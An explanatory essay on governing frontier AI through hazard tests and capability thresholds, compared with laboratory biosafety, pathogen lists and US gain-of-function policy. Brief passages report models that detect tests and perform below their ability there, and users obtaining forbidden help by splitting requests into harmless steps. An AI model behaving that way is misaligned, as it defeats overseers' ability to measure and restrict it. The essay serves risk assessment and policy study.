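# Governing Frontier AI by Hazard Tests and Alarm Thresholds

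## How governance by hazard tests and thresholds works

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the large models behind chatbots and coding agents. Most companies that build these models manage their gravest dangers in broadly the same way. They list the severely harmful things a model might do, test each new model for them, and promise stronger protections, or a halt, if a result crosses a threshold set beforehand. This method can fairly be called the "containment approach" because it is roughly how a biosafety laboratory handles a dangerous microbe. Staff establish what the microbe can do and choose protections to match.

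The terms "hazard" and "risk" come from safety engineering. A hazard is a source of possible harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives high voltage and pathogens as examples. For an AI model, the hazard is usually an ability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how severe that harm would be. A serious hazard can pose little risk if it is unlikely to cause harm, like a lethal virus in a locked freezer.

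A hazard catalogue is the list of dangers that a policy or law names and tests for. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do in a dangerous domain, and a capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A developer sets out all three in a published policy called a safety framework.

### From a named danger to a safeguard

The first step is to decide which dangers belong in the catalogue. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the large developers choose. It was published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A danger qualifies most clearly if the model adds to what existing tools such as search engines already allow, if the harm could affect many people or cost tens of billions of dollars, if there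 is a credible path to it, and if it would happen too fast to counter or could not be undone. These criteria keep the catalogue short, but they tend to exclude harms that build up slowly or spread thinly over very many people, however large the total. The forum says developers have other, more ordinary risk policies for the rest.

The next step is to build a threat model, an account of how the danger could turn into harm. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask what an AI model would contribute. They can also start from an ability the model has and ask who might abuse it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) works through a decision about whether to release a model, where the feared attacker is a software developer with no security training who wants to damage critical infrastructure. Such a person can write code but probably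 can't find an exploitable flaw and turn it into a working attack, so those are the abilities worth measuring in the model.

The test may be a set of expert questions, a simulated company network for the model to break into, or a trial that compares novices who have the model's help with novices who do not. Testers have to work to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, because otherwise they may mistake a refusal for inability. They may retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, improve the prompts, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

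The developer then sets a threshold. Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is reached when a model would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy one. Magic, a coding company, sets one of its cyberattack thresholds at a tenfold drop in what it costs a malicious expert to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. xAI instead requires that its model answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions, which measures how the finished product behaves but not the knowledge contained in the underlying model.

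When a model crosses a threshold, two groups of safeguards take effect. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model, through refusal training, filters, monitoring and restricted access. The developer then decides whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to release or to train further. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate threshold. The arrangement is an "if-then commitment": if the model can meaningfully help novices make such weapons, then these protections apply.

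Finally, the developer repeats the tests, because further training and better tools change the model. Microsoft's framework calls for a new assessment at least every six months. Naver, a Korean internet company, aims to reassess every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold.

The main advantage of this sequence is that it fixes the response before commercial pressure arrives. A company that has just finished an expensive model, with rivals about to release theirs, has a strong incentive to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that setting criteria in advance guards against this kind of motivated reasoning. Their argument is about risk thresholds, but it applies equally to capability thresholds. They also concede that a company under pressure can exploit uncertainty in the risk estimates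 to get the low number it wants. A company that wrote its own framework can usually change the thresholds too.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits harm directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A capability threshold is less direct because it limits an ability that could lead to harm. A compute threshold is even less direct because it is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues consider such counts suitable only for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

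Although harm is what matters, most AI frameworks measure capability because developers can test it. Aviation engineers have decades of failure records, but there are hardly any incidents from which to estimate the chance that an AI model helps a terrorist group succeed. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who would misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend deciding how much risk is tolerable, using that to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

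Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show what the translation from capability to risk involves. For each route to harm they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Expected harm is the number of attempts times the success rate times the harm per success. An AI model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. As an invented example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, of which the model contributed $25 million. A capability test mostly helps estimate the success rate. It provides little information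 about the number of attempts, which depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. Publishing the weights can create more exposure than offering the model as a public online service, because anyone can then remove the safety training.

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks and obtained estimates, but many of the inputs were their own illustrative guesses. The baseline for global damage, roughly $500 billion a year, had a 90% confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a number. These difficulties are a strong practical argument for staying with capability thresholds, at least for now.

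The substitution still has drawbacks. OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm, so the same model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. A capability threshold that ignores likelihood can be too strict where attackers lack access or defences are good, and too lax where a moderate ability reaches many people.

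### From the 2023 proposals to twelve company frameworks

The approach took shape within about a year. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They argued for regulating these models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly. Their proposed standards included risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, release rules tied to the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough and discussed government licensing.

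Self-regulation came first. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, with a series of AI Safety Levels, and OpenAI followed before the end of the year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

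| Element of the policy | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing meant to draw out full capability | 7 |

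The policies' lists of hazards overlap heavily. According to METR's listing, all of the twelve policies except Cohere's cover biological weapons in some form. Eleven also mention cyberattacks or malware, although Anthropic's policy at the time had set no threshold for them. Six name the automation of AI research, out of concern that AI could advance faster than people can oversee it. Other hazards appear in fewer policies. For instance, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation, and NVIDIA and Cohere include unlawful discrimination.

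Frameworks that cover the same topics can still make weak commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for so young a field, but the frameworks fall far short of them. Companies have since expanded their frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that they still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

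### What a test score can support

A test result is an imprecise measure to compare with an exact threshold. In a hypothetical case, a developer sets its threshold at 60% and tests a model on 200 independent hacking tasks. The model solves 114 of them, or 57%, and so falls just short.

If the developer had drawn a different set of 200 tasks of the same kind, the score would have been somewhat different. The 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 50% to 64% for the model's true success rate. A model whose true rate was exactly 60% would score 57% or lower about one time in five. The developer would need four times as many tasks to halve the margin.

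Suppose that a month later an outside programmer writes better scaffolding, and the same model, without retraining, solves 130 of the 200 tasks, or 65%, which is above the 60% threshold. Using more tasks in the first test would not have prevented this error. Sampling error can raise or lower a score, but weak elicitation can only lower it, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin. In this hypothetical case, the developer might act at 50% instead of 60%. A model with a true rate of 60% would then score below 50% less than one time in 500, and the margin would leave some room for better tools. The developer can only guess how large the margin should be, because nobody can test with techniques that don't exist yet.

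Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a developer tries 300 times to make a model reveal dangerous instructions, and it refuses every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 clean trials rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. At a 1% rate, a service that receives 100,000 such requests a day would fail 1,000 times daily. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean independent trials is about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

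Even that modest assurance holds only if the trials resemble real use. Attackers adapt, and a method that works once will work again, so their attempts are not statistically independent. The 300 refusals also provide no evidence about hazards that the trials did not test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that when expert probing fails to find risks, this does not show that the risks are low.

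### Five assumptions

The approach can prevent a harm only if someone has named the hazard, testers can measure it, it is a property of the object being tested, the test happens before the harm, and the safeguards work.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that evaluators can test only the capabilities they think to investigate, and that models may differ from people in ways that make those capabilities hard to anticipate. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might spot a biological threat that no human expert would. Engineers in other fields rely on long experience of what goes wrong. For frontier AI, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says it is not yet clear which hazardous events developers should be identifying.

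Measurement can fail even where everyone agrees on the danger. Some harms, such as those to fundamental rights, hardly show up in a model's performance on tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that some behave differently when they detect a test. This is a worse problem than a wide margin of error, because a model that performs below its ability in a test gives a precise, repeatable result that is wrong.

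How dangerous a model is depends partly on its tools and permissions, the people using it, and the other models it works with. A test can therefore be accurate about the model and still miss the danger in the system. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives the example of a model that gains abilities by using other models released after it was tested. The assumption that the hazard belongs to the object is easy to overlook because it holds so well for the older objects of safety regulation, such as a virus, which is about as lethal in one laboratory as in the next. Ziosi and colleagues find that most assessments still examine single models in isolation, and that company frameworks address access and setting less systematically than capability.

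Most frameworks concentrate their tests before public release, but harm can come earlier. A thief can steal the weights during training, and a company's own staff may use a model well before customers see it. Harm can also come much later, once other firms have built the model into products that the original developer never examined. Retesting helps with gradual changes in the model but is less useful for changes in how people use it.

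The last assumption, that the safeguards work, matters more than the tests, because a threshold that triggers a useless protection achieves nothing. Ziosi and colleagues say that evidence on how well AI safeguards perform is severely limited, since many are new and some have no sustained record in real conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they did, but still fairly often, and that users can sometimes obtain forbidden help by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps. Developers respond by layering protections, which works to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons.

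### Hazards without a measurement and hazards without a name

The phrase "unknown risk" covers two different situations. In the first, people know of the hazard but cannot yet measure it well. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, includes the possibility that a model might undermine human control, but the company labels its "instrumental reasoning" levels for detecting this as illustrative. Better threat models, better tests and agreement on a threshold are clearly needed, though hard to achieve. In the meantime, a developer can act as though the threshold had been crossed. Several did so in 2025, releasing new models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that the models had reached a dangerous level.

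In the other situation, nobody has thought of the hazard, so there is no test to improve and no threshold to set cautiously. A larger budget for evaluations will mostly help measure the dangers already on the list more precisely. An unlisted hazard, meaning one the current catalogue does not name, may be one that nobody has thought of or one that a committee considered and left off. The difference affects what a developer could reasonably have done. If experts had described the danger, someone made a choice that others can examine and reverse. Otherwise, the first sign is likely to be an odd result in a test of something else, a pattern in how people use the model, or an accident.

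## Laboratory biosafety: risk groups, pathogen lists and unclassified agents

Biosafety is the practice of working with dangerous organisms without infecting the staff or letting the organisms escape. The field has dealt with unlisted hazards for decades, because laboratories regularly receive organisms that aren't on any list and sometimes create new ones. In everyday laboratory safety, an unlisted organism still needs an assessment before work begins, but the US security rules for the most dangerous pathogens mostly don't cover organisms that aren't on their list.

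### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Safety specialists sort biological agents, such as bacteria and viruses, into four risk groups. The standard US manual is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its main criteria are an agent's ability to infect people or animals and make them ill, the severity of the disease, and the availability of vaccines and treatments. The World Health Organization (WHO), which recommended the four groups, also considers how the disease spreads in nature.

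Risk Group 1 agents do not normally make healthy adults ill. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or fatal disease, though a vaccine or treatment may exist. Risk Group 4 agents, such as Marburg virus, also cause serious or fatal disease, but there is usually no vaccine or treatment. Countries keep their own lists, partly because an agent that is common and treatable in one country may be exotic in another.

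Laboratories have a separate scale of four biosafety levels, or BSLs. Each level combines working practices, equipment and building features, and adds to the requirements of the level below.

| Level | Typical agents | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, no food or drink, work on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Restricted access, staff trained on the agent, a ventilated safety cabinet for work that could create splashes or mist |
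| BSL-3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | All work with the live agent inside a cabinet or similar enclosure, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward |
| BSL-4 | Marburg and Ebola viruses | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, an isolated zone, filtered exhaust air, treatment of all waste |

Anthropic borrowed this scale for its AI Safety Levels, and a US proposal would create hazard levels for AI.

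### How a risk assessment sets the level

A Risk Group 3 agent does not always belong in a BSL-3 laboratory, even though both scales run from 1 to 4. In a draft of its current manual, WHO called the assumption that it does a "misconception" that its own earlier editions had led to. The danger also depends on the procedure and on the skill of the person doing it. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes a biosafety level as the conclusion of a risk assessment, so the same organism can require different levels depending on the task, the volume and the concentration.

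NIH puts HIV in Risk Group 3, for example, but a hospital laboratory can run routine tests on infected blood at BSL-2, because the virus does not spread through the air and the volumes are small. A team that grows research quantities of the virus needs BSL-3 practices but can work in a BSL-2 room. Industrial-scale production requires a full BSL-3 facility.

US laboratories assess the hazards of the agent first, then those of the procedure. Needles, large volumes, infected animals and anything that produces a fine mist add to the danger. The staff choose a provisional biosafety level, check whether their training and equipment are adequate for it, and take the plan to a biosafety specialist or committee. The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (December 2020) has five similar steps: gather information, evaluate the risks, develop a strategy for controlling them, put the measures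 in place, and review the result.

To evaluate a risk, staff rate how likely an exposure is and how bad its consequences would be, then look up the overall risk for those two ratings on a grid. Suppose a technician will spin tubes of a dangerous bacterium in a centrifuge. A cracked tube could release a mist, so the staff might rate exposure as possible and the consequences as severe, which makes the initial risk high. Using a sealed rotor and opening it only inside a safety cabinet makes exposure unlikely. If the remaining risk is still more than the laboratory will accept, the staff must add more precautions or not do the work.

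WHO's fourth edition also moved away from numbered levels. It sets core requirements for all laboratories, with "heightened control measures" and "maximum containment measures" above them. According to the *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* from the biosafety association ABSA, the heightened measures cover what used to be BSL-2 and BSL-3, and the maximum measures correspond to BSL-4. WHO says this flexibility lets laboratories make better use of limited resources, which matters most in countries that cannot afford many high-containment rooms.

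The drawback of this flexibility is that much depends on local judgement. Two competent committees can assess the same experiment differently, and the institution that wants the work done usually assesses it. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is only advisory, and its foreword concedes that no single document could identify every combination of risks and precautions.

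NIH provides a partial check because it can attach binding conditions to its grants. A local committee overseeing genetic engineering research must currently get NIH's approval before lowering containment for any project. A draft policy would narrow this check by letting local committees decide on first requests to relax containment for Risk Group 2 agents, while NIH would still decide for Risk Groups 3 and 4 (NIH, 2026). A laboratory can thus add precautions freely but, unlike an AI company with its own safety framework, needs outside permission to remove the important ones.

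### Agents that nobody has classified

NIH's guidelines for genetic research list the agents in Risk Groups 2, 3 and 4. They state that an agent missing from these lists does not automatically belong in Risk Group 1. The laboratory has to assess the agent's risk based on its known and suspected properties, including its relationship to listed agents.

Other rules set a default level of protection that applies until someone has done the assessment. Under the US manual, an agent closely related to one that requires BSL-4 must be handled at BSL-4 until there is enough evidence to confirm or change the level. EU law requires an employer who cannot decide between two risk groups to choose the higher. WHO's previous manual set BSL-2 as the minimum for patient samples, which might contain any pathogen.

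These defaults work fairly well because a new organism usually has known relatives, and relatives tend to spread and cause disease in similar ways. Physical barriers also work regardless of species. A filter that traps airborne particles will trap an unnamed virus that travels on them. Some AI safeguards are similarly broad, such as strict limits on who can use a model, but a filter that blocks questions about pathogens offers no protection against other kinds of danger.

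Knowing an agent's family can still leave its risk group ambiguous. NIH generally lists coronaviruses in Risk Group 2, since several cause ordinary colds, but lists the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases, in Risk Group 3. A laboratory that knew only that it had a new coronavirus could have defended placing it in either group.

### SARS-CoV-2 in early 2020

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. On 9 January 2020 the Chinese authorities attributed the outbreak to a new coronavirus, and within two days researchers had made its genome public. About 79% of the sequence matched that of the original SARS virus, which was a strong reason to start from Risk Group 3. On 12 February, a day after virus taxonomists announced the name SARS-CoV-2, WHO published interim biosafety guidance for the virus. It assigned levels by the type of work:

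| Work | Containment in WHO's interim guidance |
|---|---|
| Genetic tests and sequencing of patient samples | Procedures equivalent to BSL-2 |
| Growing or isolating the virus | BSL-3, with air flowing inward |
| Antibody tests that use live virus | BSL-3, with air flowing inward |

CDC made much the same distinction for US laboratories. The distinction exists because culture multiplies the virus, so a flask can hold far more of it than a swab. A genetic test does not grow the virus, and the chemicals that extract its genetic material usually destroy the virus.

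If WHO had required BSL-3 for all work with the virus, most hospital laboratories could not have tested anyone, since few have BSL-3 rooms. If it had set BSL-2 for all of that work, researchers would have been growing a new and poorly understood respiratory virus with too little protection. WHO later presented COVID-19 as a good example of its risk-based approach, because rapid tests could take place outside laboratories while virus isolation stayed under heightened controls.

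On 3 June 2020 the European Commission added SARS-CoV-2 to the EU's list in Risk Group 3, but let diagnostic work that did not grow the virus continue at the lower containment level. By then, European laboratories had been working under sensible interim rules for more than three months.

But this was a fairly easy test of the system. The virus had a close relative that scientists had studied for 17 years, its genome was available within days of the announcement, and patients' illnesses had already shown that it was dangerous. It is hard to say how many infections the precautions prevented, because a laboratory worker who fell ill in 2020 could have caught the virus almost anywhere. Before anyone knew that the virus existed, hospital laboratories took only their general precautions when handling samples that contained it.

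### The US select agent list

The select agent list, by contrast, is meant mainly to keep the most dangerous pathogens and toxins away from people who would misuse them. Congress greatly strengthened it after the anthrax letters of 2001. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the health department lists agents that threaten people, the agriculture department lists those that threaten animals, plants or their products, and both must review their lists at least every two years.

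*What is a Select Agent?*, an archived Division of Select Agents and Toxins page from when the list had 67 entries, describes what the health department must by law consider when deciding which agents to list. The factors include how exposure affects human health, how contagious the agent is, how it passes to people, and whether treatments and vaccines exist and work. The department's reviews have also considered other factors, such as how hard it would be to decontaminate an area after a release and how heavily an outbreak would burden hospitals.

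A laboratory must register before it can keep a select agent. It must name an official responsible for compliance, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. The laboratory must also write security, biosafety and emergency plans, keep an inventory, accept inspections, get approval for each transfer and report any theft, loss or release. A hospital that finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not need to register, but it must report the finding and promptly destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory.

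Some agents are in a stricter tier, called Tier 1. The encyclopedia article *Select Agent Program* lists the criteria, including the ability to cause mass casualties or economic devastation, a low infectious dose, and a history of interest in the agent as a weapon. Boston University tells its researchers that Tier 1 agents carry extra requirements for security, biosafety and staff health. Breaking the select agent rules can bring large fines or criminal penalties.

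Because the penalties are severe, the list has to be exact. It specifies subtypes, weakened strains and quantities of toxin that do not count. This precision lets laboratories know whether the rules apply to them, but it makes the list slow to change. SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, but the health department added the virus only in October 2012, through CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012). The review that ended in January 2017 changed nothing on the department's list. The next review began in March 2020 with CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2020). It led to a proposed rule in January 2024, and its changes took effect on 16 January 2025. One of them moved Nipah virus, which can cause fatal brain inflammation, into Tier 1, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024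 SA Grams* (2024).

The government can add agents to the list faster by emergency rule. In October 2005, the health department did this for the 1918 pandemic influenza virus within weeks of scientists announcing that they had reconstructed it. In November 2021, it did the same for laboratory-made hybrids that combine SARS-CoV-2 with genes responsible for the severity of the original SARS virus. In both cases somebody had already recognised the danger. Emergency rules shorten the time between recognising a hazard and regulating it, but they don't help anyone recognise it sooner.

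The select agent rules generally do not apply to an agent until it is listed. A laboratory could hold a newly discovered virus without registration or FBI checks, even if its own biosafety committee had insisted on BSL-3. Ordinary SARS-CoV-2 was never added to the list. That was reasonable enough for a virus that soon spread worldwide, but it shows how differently the biosafety and select agent systems treat the same agent.

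Even a listed agent can escape controls if a test wrongly clears it. In 2015 investigators learned that a US Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax spores in samples that were supposed to be dead. Staff had irradiated the spores and then checked a small part of each batch for survivors. *Select Agent Program* cites a headline that put the eventual count at 575 shipments. Finding no survivors in a small sample can rule out only a fairly high survival rate, just as 300 refusals in a row cannot show that an AI model almost never fails.

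### The 2011 H5N1 experiments

In 2011 two research teams produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with a confirmed infection. A version that spread easily between people with anything like that death rate would be catastrophic.

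H5N1 was already a select agent and both teams worked in high-containment laboratories, so neither had evaded the lists. The hazard came from the new property that the experiments gave to a familiar virus, and from the published results, which might help someone else do the same. Biosafety levels govern how to do an experiment safely, and the select agent rules govern who may hold the agent. Neither required anyone to decide whether the experiment was worth doing, and NIH had funded both teams.

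The dispute therefore began when the papers were ready for publication. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details that would allow others to repeat the work. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which was extended and lasted a year. A WHO meeting in February favoured eventual publication in full. At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper but by only 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

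Supporters of the work argued that it proved H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, which some experts had doubted, and that health agencies could now watch for dangerous changes in wild strains. Critics replied that surveillance of bird flu was too patchy and slow to make much use of the information, while an accident or a deliberate release could kill enormous numbers of people. The danger was unclear, since none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, and nobody could say how well either virus would spread among people. The board's split vote reflects how speculative both the benefit and the risk were.

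### The US policy of 2012

The US government published its first policy on "dual-use research of concern" on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. The term means legitimate research that someone could readily misapply to do serious harm. A federally funded project needed extra review if it met two conditions.

First, it had to involve one of 15 named agents and toxins: highly pathogenic avian influenza virus, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, the two smallpox viruses, Ebola and Marburg viruses, foot-and-mouth disease virus, rinderpest virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders and melioidosis, botulinum neurotoxin, and the bacterial strains that produce this toxin. Second, the project had to have, or be likely to have, one of seven effects:

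- making the agent more harmful;
- defeating immunity or vaccination;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Requiring both conditions kept the number of reviews manageable but left gaps. An experiment that made a SARS-like coronavirus more transmissible met the second condition but not the first, because no coronavirus was among the 15 on the list. In October 2014 the government went beyond its list and paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals through the air.

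### From a list of agents to a list of outcomes

The policies that followed relied less and less on naming agents.

| Policy | Agents covered | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 named agents and toxins | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Any pathogen likely to cause a pandemic after enhancement | Special review before funding |
| 2024 | All select agents, all of Risk Group 4 and much of Risk Group 3, plus any pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | Review by the institution, and by the funding agency for the gravest cases |
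| 2026 | Any biological agent | No federal funding for research with the seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow |

The 2024 revision combined both methods. For one category of research, it greatly lengthened the list of agents and raised the number of experimental effects from seven to nine. Agents without a risk group came under the policy by default if the US manual recommended BSL-3 or BSL-4 for them. For the more dangerous category, pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, the revision used a definition instead of a list.

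The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, ordering officials to replace it within 120 days and to halt federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH had ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and had suspended the others.

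The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, about eleven months late. It describes itself as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach" and covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm living things, food, equipment or natural resources. It still contains a list of seven forbidden outcomes, almost word for word the seven effects from 2012. Officials removed the condition about named agents and made the list a ban on funding instead of a trigger for review.

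A list of outcomes should last longer than a list of names because it also covers viruses not yet discovered, but it can still miss some hazards. Mirror life, for example, would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses, and scientists warned in late 2024 that immune systems might fail to recognise it. Such an organism would be entirely new, so it does not fit naturally into a list of ways to make an existing agent worse. The policy covers it in a footnote that counts creating mirror organisms as "enhancing the harmful consequences" of an agent. The footnote was possible because scientists had raised the alarm before anyone could build such an organism.

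The policy makes some provision for unexpected results. Researchers must keep evaluating their work, and if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences grants for up to five years. A single independent body will review the plans for projects that could have one of the seven outcomes and advise the funding agency. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers state that their work is not covered.

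This makes the policy depend much more on judgement. It covers research only if the work could cause "significant negative societal consequences", and one test is whether experts would expect an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Reasonable experts will disagree about both. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. It also reports the harsher view of Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, that the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

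Some evidence supports the worry about overreach. 虎嗅网 reports that of 40 projects suspended since 2025, about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that one of the society's officials said the government should invest in safer facilities instead. The policy exempts developing essential medical products, but a researcher may not know at the outset whether a study will lead to one.

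In early December 2026 the change is still incomplete. The deadline for setting up the review body passed in October, and the deadline for guidance to research institutions passed in mid-November. Departments have until mid-January 2027 for other parts of the work. The suspensions remain until the guidance and the review body are both in place. NIH is also rethinking its older system. Its current guidelines apply to research with genetically engineered material, so work on an unmodified virus can fall outside them however dangerous the virus is. The draft it published in August would cover all biohazards in biomedical laboratories, including "known or potential" risks. NIH asks in its *Request for Comment* (2026) whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly for genetically modified agents.

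### DNA orders and proteins redesigned by AI

The July 2026 policy does not forbid purely computational work, such as designing a new biological agent, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. For many designs, the next safeguard is the commercial supplier that makes the DNA. Many suppliers use software to check whether an order for synthetic genes resembles a known pathogen or toxin. Like the pathogen lists, this screening can miss an agent that does not resemble anything already catalogued.

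In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI protein design tools had opened a gap in these checks. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, produced about 76,000 computer designs based on 72 harmful proteins and tested whether screening software would flag the corresponding DNA. The software caught nearly all of the original proteins. It did much worse with the redesigned ones, and one tool missed more than 75% of them, according to the news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?*.

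The researchers kept the problem confidential while they worked on a fix with screening companies and biosecurity experts. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes a ten-month effort that ended with a software fix for DNA suppliers around the world. After the fix, the tools still missed about 3% of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

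Neither percentage measures the chance that someone could make a working weapon. The team made none of the proteins, so the study could not establish how many of the redesigned versions would still be harmful. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this question using harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones, and found that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein to escape detection while keeping its activity. That was reassuring in 2025, but the tools may have improved in the more than a year since.

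The episode is a good example of finding a hazard before it causes harm. The dangerous proteins were all familiar, but the screening companies had not prepared for a new way to disguise them. Experts looked for one and could repair the software without waiting for a change in the law. The repair covers the kind of redesign the team tested. A harmful protein that resembles no known toxin would be harder to detect, because the software would have nothing to compare it with.

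Better software also helps little if suppliers don't run it. The executive order of May 2025 called for new federal screening rules within 90 days. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) pointed out that more than 400 days had passed and it was unclear whether the rules existed. The White House released them on 5 November 2026. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that under the new rules, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test and verify the screeners. The government had previously relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. The rules also require suppliers to check who their customers are, screen orders of 50 or more DNA letters and report suspicious orders.

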